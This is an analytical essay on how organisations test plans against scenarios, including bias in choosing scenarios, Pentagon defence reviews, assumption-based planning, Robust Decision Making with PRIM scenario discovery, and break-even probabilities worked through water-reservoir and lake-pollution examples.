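Planners who select a single scenario don't always choose one that favours their plan. *Lost in Projection*, a study of climate risk assessments, criticises planners for "cherry-picking" one future from a set that climate scientists had meant them to consider together, but several of the planners it describes picked a severe one. Those in Otago, O'ahu and Alameda used a high-emissions scenario, and those in the Turkish municipality of Kadıköy assumed a one-metre rise in sea level. A plan that copes with such a future has passed a hard test of how well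 it protects against climate change, but the test doesn't show whether the money would be well spent if the climate changed less.

Planners can also weaken a check by using the same scenarios to design the plan and to test it. In *Animal Health Surveillance in Scotland in 2030*, workshop participants used draft scenarios to think of strategies, then compared how well each strategy held up across all five scenarios. The organisers later examined ten strategies in every scenario, so they could not leave out awkward combinations. But strategies devised with five futures in mind ought to do fairly well in those five. This is less of a problem for comparing the strategies with each other, which was the purpose of the exercise, than for claiming that any of them is robust. A sixth scenario, written by someone who had not seen the strategies, would be a better test of robustness.

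### Choosing the standard and the activities

The owners of a plan can also choose the standard after they see the payoffs, as the water board could by setting it at 20, the reservoir's worst result. And they can choose which activities to count. If an organisation runs twenty projects, and each independently has a 10% chance of being useful in some unlikely future, the chance that at least one is useful is 88%. A report on that future can then describe the useful project at length. ExxonMobil's test against the net-zero scenario had a related weakness, because it counted activities the company would take up only if the scenario came about.

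These choices multiply, so three sets of scenarios, two standards and two lists of activities give planners twelve ways to run the check. Suppose each version is as good as the strict check in the first table, which a fragile plan passes only 20% of the time. If the versions are independent, a fragile plan has a 93% chance of passing at least one of the twelve. A robust plan will almost certainly pass one too, so learning that a plan passed some unspecified version raises confidence that it is robust from 50% to only 52%. With three versions to choose from, confidence rises to 67%. Real versions of a check overlap, so less of the check's value as evidence is lost, but the loss can still be large.

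Passing a lenient, badly run check is weak evidence for the plan. It isn't normally evidence against the plan, unless outsiders have reason to think that the planners also ran a stricter check and would have published a pass. In that case, silence about the stricter check suggests that the plan failed it. Given the strict check's pass rates and 50% initial confidence in the plan, this silence should lower confidence to 20%, and a pass on the lenient check would raise it to only about 23%. But many organisations never run the stricter check, and then their silence is much weaker evidence against the plan.

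Planners can avoid most of these problems by writing down the scenarios, the standard and the list of activities before they work out any payoffs. They should also publish every result.

### Added scenarios in American defence reviews

Gunzinger (2013) claims that something like this selection happened in the Pentagon. Gunzinger, a retired Air Force colonel, was the principal director of the Pentagon's central staff for its 2006 defence review. The Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a Washington think tank, published his report, *Shaping America's Future Military*.

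The Pentagon completed four such reviews between 1997 and 2010. Each kept the 1993 planning basis of two regional wars and added missions or combinations of scenarios, such as homeland defence and long campaigns against insurgents. Gunzinger argues that these additions let the armed services justify programmes they already had, because the services may have been able to "pick and choose" the cases that supported the forces they preferred. He writes that the 2010 scenario analyses arguably "did not so much inform the defense program as validate it".

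His main evidence is how little the forces changed in seventeen years.

| | 1993 review | 2010 review |
|---|---|---|
| Active Army divisions | 10 | 10 |
| Marine expeditionary forces | 3 | 3 |
| Aircraft carriers | 11, plus 1 in reserve | 11 |
| Attack submarines | 45 to 55 | 53 to 55 |
| Bombers | up to 184 | 162 |
| Navy ships | 346 | 288 |

The services' shares of the basic defence budget also stayed roughly constant after the Cold War. The Pentagon took the list of forces for its 2010 review from the existing programme. The services drew up their budgets too early for the 2012 strategic guidance to inform them fully. Gunzinger thinks the largest changes came from the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan and from budget cuts. The fleet of unmanned aircraft, for instance, grew from about 170 in 2002 to well over 7,500.

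This is reasonable evidence that the added scenarios had little influence on the forces. It is weaker evidence that the services chose scenarios to suit themselves, because the forces could have stayed the same for other reasons, several of which Gunzinger mentions. The 2006 review called for new capabilities to counter threats in the Pacific, but they received no extra money. The 2010 review came shortly after the defence secretary, Robert Gates, had ordered $330 billion of cuts to defence programmes, and during two wars that he had made the first priority. Gunzinger also had a position to defend, since he was arguing for a shift towards long-range aircraft and naval forces.

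Gunzinger's evidence about the content of the scenarios is more persuasive. In the 1993 scenarios, American forces had bases close to the enemy, control of the air and secure communications, much as they did in the Gulf War of 1991. He says the Pentagon kept using scenarios of a few conventional wars in the same two regions. A force designed for another Gulf War would probably do well in a scenario resembling one.

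The Pentagon said its 2010 framework was new in preparing for a wider range of operations, and some of the cases were demanding. One, from a study of transport needs, combined two overlapping land campaigns in different regions with three emergencies at home and the continuing war in Afghanistan. A force that could handle all of this would have passed a hard test of whether it was large enough. But Gunzinger mainly objects to the kinds of equipment and opponents that the scenarios left out.

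Scenarios could also count against a programme. In 1997 the Pentagon limited its fleet of B-2 stealth bombers to 21, reasoning that it would not need more to stop invasions in Korea and the Gulf. Planners expected the bombers to matter most in the first days of one war and then move to a second. Although the Pentagon had another reason to accept this result, because it was trying to stay within a spending limit, the case still shows that a scenario analysis could support a decision that a programme's owners would not have chosen.

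### Do planners revise their plans or grow more confident?

The best evidence on working planners comes from Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*. They ran workshops at three American transport agencies that were choosing investments for the next thirty years. The agencies picked the participants for their knowledge, and most were executives or government planners.

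At two of the agencies, the experts said whether the agency should make each investment and how sure they were. They answered before seeing any scenario, again after a morning spent on one scenario, and a third time after seeing how the investments had fared in all of them. The researchers assigned the experts to scenarios at random but kept a similar mix of professions in each group.

Many experts changed their recommendation or how sure they were of it. At a state transport department, 55% of 343 judgements differed between the first and last answers, and at an ocean port, 69% of 285 did. But experts as a group became neither more nor less confident. At the port, their average confidence was 81% in both the first and last answers.

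The average stayed steady because changes in opposite directions offset each other. After a single scenario, the port's experts changed 288 of 404 judgements. The table shows how those changes depended on whether the experts working on that scenario had voted the investment useful or wasteful in it.

| Investment's rating in the scenario | Judgements changed | More favourable | Less favourable |
|---|---|---|---|
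| Useful | 62 | 63% | 37% |
| Wasteful | 70 | 31% | 69% |
| Neither | 156 | 48% | 52% |

The experts were supposed to judge each investment over the next thirty years, whichever future occurred, but their opinions shifted towards how it had performed in the one scenario the researchers gave them. If planners generally react this way, whoever chooses the scenarios can influence their conclusions about a plan. An organisation that looked only at favourable scenarios would probably become more attached to its plan, although the experiment did not test this directly.

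The result has weaknesses. The experts' own votes decided whether an investment counted as useful, so someone who came to like a project during the discussion could both vote for it and recommend it. The study also had no control group, because the agencies wanted every expert's advice. Some people might have changed their answers after a day's discussion even without any scenarios.

Experts who began with the highest level of confidence changed about 36% of their judgements after one scenario at both agencies, compared with the agencies' averages of 56% and 71%. Phadnis and colleagues point out that this may partly reflect the study's design, since someone who is already certain can't become more confident.

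The third workshop, at a federal agency, was about how firmly to commit money. Before using scenarios, the 27 experts recommended funding specific projects, the least flexible approach, in 65% of their answers. Afterwards that share fell to 50%, and support for one of the more flexible approaches rose from 12% to 23%. The researchers report both changes as highly significant, but their test probably overstates the certainty because it treats the 351 pairs of answers as independent when each expert supplied thirteen of them. The changes are still in the direction that supporters of scenario planning would hope for.

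Earlier experiments on confidence, which Phadnis and colleagues summarise, had conflicting results. In 1993 Paul Schoemaker found that business students gave wider ranges for their forecasts after using scenarios, a sign of lower confidence. In 1996 Kuhn and Sniezek found that psychology students who used scenarios were more confident in their forecasts than a control group. Schoemaker's result now looks doubtful, because Derbyshire, Belton and colleagues (2023) report in *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science* that they too failed to reproduce it in a similar experiment.

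Scenarios can affect choices even if average confidence stays the same. In *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017) asked participants to explore a large set of options with a computer tool and recommend a strategy for managing a fishery. The tool presented the uncertain future to some participants as scenarios and to others as forecasts. The forecasts gave best-estimate probabilities, according to an earlier description of the project (Center for Climate Systems Research, *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*). Both groups explored the options in much the same way, but the scenario group chose robust strategies significantly more often, apparently because they paid more attention to the worst futures.

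This supports using scenarios to choose a plan. It gives less support for using them to review an existing plan, because the participants chose from a wide range of options and had no existing plan to defend. The project description also called the successful adaptive strategy the "right" decision, but a planner who trusted the best-estimate probabilities might reasonably disagree.

*Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (Meissner and Wulf, 2013) reports an experiment in which 252 graduate management students were randomly assigned to a full scenario exercise, part of one or a control group. Scenario planning reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same outcomes are described differently. It also improved decision quality, as rated by the students themselves, more than traditional planning tools did. Derbyshire and colleagues question how far the results apply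 to executives, whose real decisions involve many connected factors that an exercise leaves out.

*Overcoming strategic persistence* (Healey and Hodgkinson, 2024) reports the experiment closest to reviewing an existing plan. Players in a business simulation had to abandon a previously successful strategy in order to succeed. Those who imagined several scenarios were more likely to switch, because the exercise helped them believe in the new strategy. The effect also depended on how the players had performed beforehand, so the exercise may not help every organisation equally.

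Case studies suggest that organisations can resist in other ways. *Scenario planning interventions in organizations* compares a successful exercise with a failed one and describes managers who defend a failing strategy, put off the decision or pass it to someone else. Such failures are valuable evidence because, as *Towards a (Pragmatic) Science of Strategic Intervention* points out, most published accounts of scenario planning are success stories. Readers of those accounts, much like a board that has seen only the favourable scenarios, see little of what can go wrong.

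People often revise their judgements after scenario work, and the better studies do not find that it generally makes them more confident. The experiments do not show whether it leads organisations to better plans, because they measured opinions and choices in workshops, classrooms and games. They did not follow real plans for decades to see which ones worked, or compare planners who saw a fair selection of scenarios with planners who saw only those that favoured their plans.

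### When a pass is only to be expected

A plan may pass every check because somebody chose it to work in a wide range of futures. Suppose the utility's engineers had compared a hundred designs in dozens of futures and kept the mixed programme because it did well in nearly all of them. They would expect it to pass further checks, and a critic would be wrong to find that result suspiciously convenient.

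The arithmetic supports the engineers. If their earlier work justified 90% confidence that the plan was robust, a pass on the strict check would raise this to 97%, and a pass on the lenient one would raise it to 91%. Either pass adds little because confidence was already high. Even a failure on the strict check would leave confidence at 69%, so the engineers would be right to look for a fault in the check as well as in the plan.

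This defence depends on a record of which rival plans the engineers rejected and which futures they used to choose between them. They should also count that evidence only once. If they chose the plan because it did well in thirty scenarios, it is bound to pass the same thirty again, and they learn nothing new from repeating the test.

The Pentagon could offer a version of this defence. It had paid separately for flexibility during the Cold War, so its force should do well in many scenarios, and that success would not prove that anyone had chosen the scenarios to make the force look good. Gunzinger's best answer is that ground forces were at first unprepared for the insurgencies in Iraq and Afghanistan, a kind of conflict that had received little attention in the earlier reviews. The force could handle some range of conflicts, but the scenarios had not shown the limits of that range.

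The water board has a weaker claim to the defence. It favoured the reservoir for its performance under steady growth, not in a drought or a collapse of demand, so it had no earlier evidence that the reservoir would do well in a range of futures.

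## Searching for the futures in which a plan fails

The water board picked two unlikely futures and asked what good the reservoir would do in each. It could have started from the reservoir and looked for futures in which the plan would fail. Planners have two well-developed methods for this, one based mainly on documents and interviews and the other on computer models. Both make premise 3 more credible, because the people running the check are trying to show that the plan fails. If they search thoroughly and find few failures, the board has much better evidence than a pass in two scenarios would give it. A failure shows the board where the plan needs attention, but it is not in itself a reason to drop the plan, because nearly every plan fails in some future.

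### Listing what a plan takes for granted

RAND, an American research organisation, developed assumption-based planning for the US Army from the late 1980s. The army had been looking thirty years ahead by extending current trends, which is least reliable when the future is most uncertain. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, start instead from something planners can find out, which is what their current plan assumes. The method has five steps:

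1. List the important assumptions. An assumption is a claim about the future on which the plan rests, and it is important if the organisation would have to change the plan significantly should the claim prove false.
2. Find the vulnerable ones. An assumption is vulnerable if some plausible event could make it false within the period the plan covers.
3. Choose signposts, which are events or thresholds that clearly show an assumption becoming weaker or stronger.
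4. Choose shaping actions, which help to keep an assumption true (or to make it fail, if that would be better for the organisation).
5. Choose hedging actions, which prepare the organisation for an assumption's failure.

Suppose the reservoir plan assumes that the company behind the town's main industry will stay. The utility could treat a halt in the company's local investment as a signpost. It could offer the company a long contract at a lower price, which is a shaping action. As a hedge, it could build the dam in two stages and start the second only when demand requires it.

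Hedging takes the most imagination. Dewar and colleagues recommend that planners describe a world in which an important assumption has already failed, then ask what the organisation could do now to prepare for it. Building scenarios from the plan's weak points makes it somewhat harder for its owners to choose futures that suit it.

An assumption counts as important here only if the plan would have to change substantially were it false. The RAND team studied a draft of the army's future fighting doctrine, interviewed the people who had written it and agreed with them on a list of 23 assumptions. One was that the army would fight alongside the forces of other countries. The army had spent a great deal of money and effort preparing for this, but the assumption did not count as important because the army could carry on in much the same way if it had to fight alone. The assumption that American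 long-range weapons would be effective did count, because the doctrine would be in serious trouble if they were not.

The doctrine stated 15 of the 23 assumptions and left the other eight implicit. Implicit assumptions are harder to establish, because the planners may not accept that they made them. The RAND team had to build a case from the documents, for example by showing that the doctrine relied on long-range weapons and never discussed what to do if they failed.

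Dewar's later book, also titled *Assumption-Based Planning*, describes a case in which this kind of work changed a plan. His team found that a proposed military doctrine assumed the United States would keep its lead in long-range weapons, and the military revised the doctrine to deal explicitly with keeping that lead. In late 2000, the team told a manufacturing company's head of planning that the company's plans seemed to assume the economic boom would continue. He was taken aback but agreed to consider a downturn. The market fell before the company had finished, and Dewar says the company was neither entirely prepared nor entirely surprised. These accounts, by a developer of the method, show that it can uncover assumptions planners have missed, but they don't show how much the organisations gained.

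### Robust Decision Making step by step

A person reading a plan may see that it depends on rainfall, population and the price of energy, and still be unable to tell which combination of the three would defeat it. In Robust Decision Making, analysts use a computer to find such combinations. They usually work as follows:

1. Build a model. The analysts identify the uncertain factors outside the planners' control, the actions the planners can take, the relationships that turn these into results, and the measures for judging the results.
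2. List the plans, including the existing one and some serious rivals.
3. Set a plausible range for each uncertain factor and generate hundreds or thousands of futures, each with its own combination of values.
4. Run every plan in every future and record its regret, or whether it meets a set standard.
5. Find the conditions that separate the futures in which a plan succeeds from those in which it fails. This step is called scenario discovery.
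6. Revise the plan so that it does better under those conditions, and run it again.

The analysts choose the futures to cover the ranges evenly, so nobody has to say how probable any of them is before step 5. In a common technique called Latin hypercube sampling, they divide each factor's range into as many equal intervals as there are runs and place exactly one run in each interval.

The number of runs they need rises steeply with the number of uncertain factors. Torres Lahoz, Azevedo and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning*, use a measure of how densely the runs fill the space of possible futures:

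*J* = *n*^(1/*k*),

where *n* is the number of runs and *k* the number of uncertain factors. If the runs formed a regular grid, *J* would be the number of values tried for each factor. The suggested minimum is somewhere between 1.5 and 3, a range that its proponents chose by judgement. A *J* of 3 takes 243 runs with five factors and 59,049 with ten. Complex models can be too slow for this, so Torres Lahoz and colleagues propose starting with fewer runs and adding new ones inside or at the edges of the regions where failures have already appeared.

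In step 6, the planners can either change the plan so that it does acceptably in more futures without further intervention, or add a monitoring system, much like a signpost, and change course when a measurement crosses a threshold. Torres Lahoz and colleagues think the second, adaptive option may be more attractive, but warn that it is often infeasible to design.

### How an algorithm isolates the failures

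Bryant (2009), in *Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms*, describes scenario discovery as using algorithms to identify sets of plausible future conditions that may lead to unacceptable results. Planners can then hedge against those conditions. The algorithm's output is a short description called a box, which sets limits on one or more of the uncertain factors, such as "drought longer than two years and demand growing by more than 1% a year". Two percentages show how well a box describes the failures:

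coverage = failures inside the box ÷ all failures

density = failures inside the box ÷ all futures inside the box

A box with low coverage misses many of the failures, and one with low density includes many futures in which the plan does well.

Suppose the water utility's analysts test the reservoir in 100 futures that combine ten levels of drought with ten levels of demand growth. They count a payoff below 50 as a failure. A faster-growing town empties the reservoir sooner, so a milder drought can make it fail. In their model, the reservoir fails whenever the two levels add up to 15 or more, which happens in 21 of the 100 futures. The table shows some of the boxes they could draw.

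| Box | Futures inside | Failures inside | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All futures | 100 | 21 | 100% | 21% |
| Both levels 5 or higher | 36 | 21 | 100% | 58% |
| Both levels 6 or higher | 25 | 19 | 90% | 76% |
| Both levels 7 or higher | 16 | 15 | 71% | 94% |
| Drought 7 or higher, growth 8 or higher | 12 | 12 | 57% | 100% |

As the box shrinks, density rises and coverage falls. No box scores 100% on both, because a box limits each factor separately, while the reservoir's failures depend on the sum of the two factors. A utility deciding when to start an expensive emergency scheme should favour density, because it will want few false alarms, but if it is deciding which futures to study further, it should favour coverage.

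The analysts could find these boxes by looking at a chart if there were only two factors, but with ten or twenty they need an algorithm, most often the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM). PRIM starts with a box around all the runs and repeatedly peels a thin slice off one edge, each time removing the slice that leaves the highest share of failures inside. The analysts then choose one of the boxes produced along the way. They can also set aside the runs in that box and start again to look for a separate group of failures. The utility would need to do this if it included futures in which demand falls, because the reservoir also does badly in those futures, but for a different reason.

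Another algorithm builds a decision tree that divides the whole space into separate regions. It often achieves better coverage and density than PRIM, but Torres Lahoz and colleagues report that it tends to use too many regions for policymakers to understand.

PRIM's boxes can be hard to interpret too. In a worked example in EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, 89 of 882 model runs are of interest. PRIM's first box contains 45 runs, all of them of interest, so its density is 100% and its coverage 51%. But the box sets limits on six factors, and a board would struggle to plan around six conditions. Some of the limits may also reflect chance patterns in the runs. *A generalized many objective optimization approach for scenario discovery* (2018) lists this tendency to overfit among PRIM's drawbacks. Analysts can apply a statistical test to each limit and reject any box with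 a limit that fails.

Once the utility knows that the reservoir fails when severe drought and rapid growth coincide, it can revise the plan. Suppose that with a lower dam and a reopened well, the reservoir fails only when the two levels add up to 17 or more. Failures then drop from 21 to 10. A new box with both levels at 8 or higher contains eight of the ten failures and only one success. The utility could then revise the plan again or accept failure in such extreme conditions.

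### A carbon tax, a technology subsidy or both

Robalino and Lempert (2000), in *Carrots and sticks for new technology*, used an early form of this method to study climate policy. Governments can tax carbon emissions, subsidise low-emission technology, or do both. Economic theory generally favours the tax, because a subsidy is an inefficient way to cut emissions unless some market failure is holding the technology back. Robalino and Lempert asked when it would be worth adding a subsidy.

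The model represents a world economy in which many energy users choose between high-emission technologies (such as coal power), medium-emission ones (such as natural gas) and low-emission ones (such as renewables or new nuclear plants). The users differ in how they weigh cost against performance and in how much risk they will accept. They learn how well a technology works partly from others who have tried it, and a technology can become cheaper as more users adopt it. Early adopters may therefore help later ones without being paid for it.

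The model has more than 40 parameters, and many of them lack good estimates. Robalino and Lempert used a computer to search for combinations of parameter values with which the model reproduced the 1995 market shares of the energy technologies, matched current emissions and energy use, and never showed a new technology growing from 1% to 50% of the market in less than twenty years. The search produced 1,611 plausible combinations. Across these, annual carbon emissions during the twenty-first century ranged from about 1 billion tons to over 30 billion.

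The tax in their study started at $100 per ton of carbon and rose by 5% a year, with rules that held it back if it cost more than the harm from emissions or if the world economy began to shrink. The subsidy paid 40% of the cost of low-emission technology. It ended permanently when the technology reached half of the market, or after fifteen years if the technology had not reached a fifth. The combined policy used both. Robalino and Lempert scored each policy by the total value of world output from 1995 to 2045, discounted to the present, and calculated each policy's regret.

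The researchers used the 1,611 combinations to find the four parameters that mattered most to the spread of low-emission technology. These were how far costs fall as more people adopt a technology, how much users learn from each other, how varied their preferences are and how strongly they dislike risk. The researchers then compared the policies on a grid of values for these four and for the damage from climate change, with everything else at its average, instead of in all 1,611 combinations.

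When users were similar, learned little from each other and saw costs fall only slightly, the tax alone did best, as standard theory predicts. Once the differences between users, the learning and the cost reductions were more than negligible, the combined tax and subsidy did better. The subsidy alone was never viable. Robalino and Lempert explain that a tax raises costs for everybody, while a subsidy mainly attracts people already inclined to adopt early, whose experience then benefits the rest.

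In one set of runs with moderate learning, cost reductions and climate damage, the tax alone was better if all users had the same preferences. The combined policy quickly became more attractive as preferences became more varied, but beyond a certain point further variety made no difference. Very low or very high risk aversion also favoured the combined policy, while levels in between moved the results towards the tax alone. If users hardly minded risk, the subsidy sped up adoption at little cost. If they were very cautious, a few bad early experiences could delay a technology for years, and the subsidy helped to get it started.

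Robalino and Lempert estimate that policymakers would need to see only about a one-in-three chance that these social benefits are important before preferring the combined policy. They divided the remaining probability equally among several levels of benefit, and a different division could change the estimate.

Robalino and Lempert then tried to refute their own conclusion by searching about 5,000 points across the full ranges of the parameters for any at which the tax alone would beat the combined policy. Besides the exceptions they already knew about, they found others when users did not learn from each other at all, when users learned a little but had identical preferences, and when energy costs had no effect on economic growth. At some other points, chance variation was too great to tell which policy was better. They accept that such a search cannot prove there are no other exceptions,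 but it makes their result considerably more credible than a comparison in a few chosen futures would.

The study is a good example of a search that describes a policy's limits as well as its successes, but it is weaker as advice on how much to spend. Robalino and Lempert call their models and data "very crude" and say that random contact between users is almost certainly a poor picture of how people learn about technology. They also chose the tax and the subsidy that each did best at average parameter values, then combined the two. A combination designed as a whole might have done better still, though their preliminary tests suggested that this shortcut did not matter much.

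### Trees and stress in Copenhagen

Torres Lahoz and colleagues applied scenario discovery to a more local question, whether planting more vegetation would reduce stress among people in Copenhagen. They predicted stress by combining detailed data about Copenhagen with a model based on emotional responses recorded during an outdoor experiment in Lisbon.

More vegetation generally went with lower stress, but it helped less in dense, crowded surroundings and for people with certain traits, such as extraversion. If a city planned its planting from the average effect, stress could fall less than expected in its busiest districts, where it might have to reduce crowding as well. The model's link with Lisbon calls for caution, since people in Copenhagen may respond differently to trees. Torres Lahoz and colleagues mainly wanted to give planners a practical example of the method, so the study is better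 evidence of what a search can find than of how a city will act on the findings.

They also describe an earlier study of a transport plan that used a simple model and a limited version of Robust Decision Making. In that study, the plan's success depended more on the economy and energy than on the transport policy. The planners could not control either, but could at least watch both for signs of trouble.

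### What a search can miss

A computer can search only the futures its model contains. Robalino and Lempert modelled the switch from one energy technology to another, but left out any effect of the policies on invention or on how fast energy efficiency improves. The results also depend on the form of the equations. In earlier work they had calculated climate damage from each year's emissions instead of from the carbon dioxide accumulated in the atmosphere, and the results were less favourable to the combined policy. Trying thousands of parameter values within one version of the model would not have revealed this difference.

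Analysts have to decide which futures are plausible enough to include in the model. In the water example, the reservoir failed in 21% of the futures tested. If the analysts had considered the three worst levels of drought too far-fetched to include, it would have failed in 6 of the remaining 70 futures, or 9%. If they had stopped at level 4, they would have found no failures. Robalino and Lempert used the historical record to set some of their limits, which is more defensible than guessing. Their twenty-year limit let new technologies spread faster than energy technologies had in the past, but it excluded any future in which one spread even faster.

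People working without a computer face the same difficulty. Dewar begins his book with a group of American officers who meet in 1940 to think of events that could lead to war, and dismiss the suggestion that Japan might attack a naval base in Hawaii from the air. Dewar and colleagues also mention Swiss watchmakers, who made the first digital watch but thought it a curiosity with little to do with their trade. Dewar and colleagues advise planners to keep an assumption on the list when in doubt, and to get the agreement of the organisation's leaders before removing any to save time. They also think repeating the exercise in each planning cycle will gradually reveal more of the missed assumptions. Outsiders may help too, since Dewar finds that when planners circulate a list as "all the load-bearing assumptions we could think of", fresh readers often add something that seems obvious to them.

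There is also little long-run evidence that organisations do better if they use these methods. Dewar and colleagues write that nothing can prove a planning method's worth in the short term, and that watching one plan over time can do so only if a competing plan runs alongside it. Organisations can rarely follow two strategies for twenty years to compare them. Dewar and colleagues propose judging a method by whether planners find it useful, and by that standard they consider assumption-based planning a success within the army. But planners could find a method useful because it makes their work easier or more persuasive, even if it does not lead to better results. The experiments on people who use scenarios do not show whether the methods improve results, because none of the experiments followed real plans.

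The developers reply that they offer a way to frame a choice, which people still have to make. Dewar and colleagues say their method does not remove the need for critical judgement, and that a plan made under great uncertainty will be only as good as the insight and care of the people making it. In their method, planners identify what could go wrong and recommend responses, and the organisation's leaders choose among them. Robalino and Lempert similarly ask what a policymaker would have to believe to prefer one policy to another. Someone with good probabilities can apply them to the same set of futures and calculate expected values.

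This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the computer is making the decision. It is less good at addressing the worry about what the search leaves out, because the people who build the model and set its ranges influence which choices the leaders consider. If the utility's analysts include only futures in which demand grows, the board will hear a lot about drought but won't learn that the reservoir does even worse when demand collapses.

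## How likely an unlikely future must be before the plan should change

The water board knows that the reservoir does poorly in a long drought and worse if demand collapses. Whether it should switch plans depends on how likely those futures are. The board puts their combined probability at 20%, and at that level the reservoir still scores higher than the mixed programme, by 87 points to 85.5. Because the lead is so small, the board needs to know how much more likely the two futures would have to be for the mixed programme to score higher.

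### Three meanings of "the best plan"

Planners who call a plan the best one could mean any of these:

- It has the highest payoff in the likeliest scenario.
- It has the highest expected value on the planners' own probabilities.
- It still has the highest expected value if those probabilities are wrong by as much as they might well be.

The reservoir is the best plan for the likeliest scenario and has a higher expected value than the mixed programme, but a plan can have the first advantage without the second. If the board had put steady growth at 75% and kept a drought three times as likely as a collapse, the reservoir would still be the best plan for steady growth, but the mixed programme would have the higher expected value, by 84.4 points to 83.8.

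A plan built around the most probable outlook will usually perform best if that outlook comes true. Planners who claim that the plan is robust need something closer to the last item on the list, since neither of the other two establishes robustness.

### The break-even probability

The *break-even probability* is the probability of a scenario at which two plans have equal expected value. To find it for steady growth, write *g* for the probability of growth and keep drought and collapse at 3 to 1. If growth occurs, the reservoir does 10 points better than the mixed programme. If it doesn't, the reservoir does 30 points worse in a drought and 40 points worse in a collapse, an average loss of

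3/4 × 30 + 1/4 × 40 = 32.5.

The reservoir's overall lead is therefore

10*g* - 32.5(1 - *g*) = 42.5*g* - 32.5.

This is zero when *g* is 32.5/42.5, or 76.5%. The board's estimate is 80%, so a shift of less than four percentage points reverses the choice. In general, when one plan gains in the likely future and loses elsewhere,

break-even probability of the likely future = loss ÷ (gain + loss).

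The 3 to 1 ratio is also an estimate, but it affects the choice only when growth is between 75% and 80% likely. The break-even probability of growth would be 75% if drought were the only alternative and 80% if collapse were. Above 80%, the reservoir is ahead however the board divides the remaining probability, and below 75%, the mixed programme is. The board can also raise the probability of one unlikely future at a time, taking the extra from growth. The mixed programme overtakes the reservoir once the probability of collapse rises from 5% to more than 8%, or that of drought from 15% to more than 18.75%.

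Few boards could justify an estimate of 80% over one of 76%, but they may find it easier to say whether growth has more than about a one-in-four chance of failing. If every credible estimate lies on the same side of the break-even probability, the board doesn't need to agree on an exact figure.

A small error in the probability can reverse the board's choice, but the board would lose little, because each percentage point changes the reservoir's lead by less than half a point. The table gives expected values for a range of probabilities, with drought and collapse still at 3 to 1, and includes the reservoir with the lower dam and reopened well.

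| Probability of steady growth | Reservoir | Reservoir with lower dam and well | Mixed programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 74 | 77.1 | 81 |
| 70% | 80.5 | 82.3 | 83.3 |
| 80% | 87 | 87.6 | 85.5 |
| 90% | 93.5 | 92.8 | 87.8 |

If the probability of growth could be anywhere from 70% to 90%, the original reservoir's expected value is at most 2.75 points below the mixed programme's, while the mixed programme's can be 5.75 points below the reservoir's. So being close to the break-even point is not in itself a reason to choose the mixed programme, even though most measures of robustness favour it. The altered reservoir does better than either on this test. It has the highest expected value of the three when growth is between 73% and 84% likely, and it is less than one point behind the best plan across the whole range.

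By Savage's averaging argument, a board that thinks 70% and 90% equally credible should act on 80%, so the original reservoir keeps its lead. But the doubt makes it worth finding out more before building. If the board could learn from a study which figure was right, it could build the mixed programme at 70% and the reservoir at 90%, for an average of 88.4 points instead of 87. The study would therefore be worth up to about 1.4 points. With the altered reservoir on the list, the study would be worth only about 0.8, because that plan does nearly as well at either figure, so the board would gain less from knowing which is right.

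The risk that an optimal plan is brittle matters little in this choice, because even if growth is only 60% likely, the reservoir is 7 points behind the mixed programme and still far better than doing nothing.

### A lake with a hidden threshold

*Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses* (Lempert and Collins, 2007) studies a problem with much less even stakes. A village beside a clear lake wants economic development, which will add phosphorus to the water. The lake will suddenly turn cloudy, perhaps permanently, if the phosphorus rises above a critical concentration that nobody knows exactly.

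In the simple computer model, the lake retains a fifth of its phosphorus from one year to the next. It receives about 0.1 units a year from natural sources, plus whatever the village adds. Above the threshold, the lake also recycles another 0.25 units a year into the water. The villagers gain one point for each unit of pollution they allow, lose ten points for each cloudy year, and take a small penalty when they cut pollution. They discount the future at 3% a year. They believe the threshold is between 0.3 and 0.9, most probably around 0.8.

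A clear lake settles at a concentration of (0.1 + pollution)/0.8. Leaving aside random variation, the village could add almost 0.62 units of pollution a year without turning the lake cloudy if the threshold were 0.9, but only about 0.14 if it were 0.3. The lower threshold would also make a mistake almost impossible to undo, because a cloudy lake would settle at about 0.44, still above 0.3, even if the village stopped polluting. The villagers also can't safely wait for better information, because in this model they can measure the threshold accurately only when the concentration is close to it.

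If the villagers trust their best guess completely, their optimal strategy is to start with 0.31 units of pollution and raise this by at most 0.027 a year, with a modest safety margin. ENGS 199.20's *Lab 4* (2025), a course exercise based on the study, compares this with a very cautious strategy that starts at 0.01 units and keeps about twice the safety margin. The exercise simulated a hundred years of each strategy a hundred times and scored each strategy by its average discounted total.

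| True threshold | Optimal strategy | Cautious strategy | Regret of the worse strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 15.2 | 7.3 | 8.0 |
| 0.3 | -310.8 | -17.4 | 293.4 |

With the low threshold, the first year's pollution is enough to push the lake past the critical point. Cloudy water every year for a century would mean a loss of about 325 points, so the optimal strategy comes close to the worst possible result. By the time the villagers learn that their estimate was wrong, cutting pollution does almost no good.

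The break-even formula gives 293.4/(293.4 + 8.0), or about 97%. The villagers would prefer the optimal strategy only if they thought the high threshold was more than about 37 times as likely as the low one. The water board needs odds of only 3.25 to 1 to prefer the reservoir.

The figure of 37 to 1 illustrates the method and is not a finding of the original study. The exercise's author could not fully reproduce Lempert and Collins's results, and had to estimate the cautious strategy from one of their charts. The calculation also compares the two ends of the range. Lempert and Collins weigh a strategy's average regret under the best-guess distribution against its average regret under a worst-case one:

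score = *z* × regret under best guess + (1 - *z*) × regret under worst case,

where *z* is the villagers' confidence in their best guess and a lower score is better. If the villagers' alternative to the best guess were a spread of possible thresholds, and not the certainty of the lowest one, the odds they needed would be lower.

At *z* = 1 the villagers maximise expected utility, and at *z* = 0 they consider only the worst case, as someone applying a strict precautionary rule might. Such rules are often criticised for demanding the same caution however good the evidence of safety is. With a value in between, the villagers can be more cautious when they have less reason to trust the science. Lempert and Collins similarly claim that robust approaches in general capture the spirit of the precautionary principle and address some of its shortcomings.

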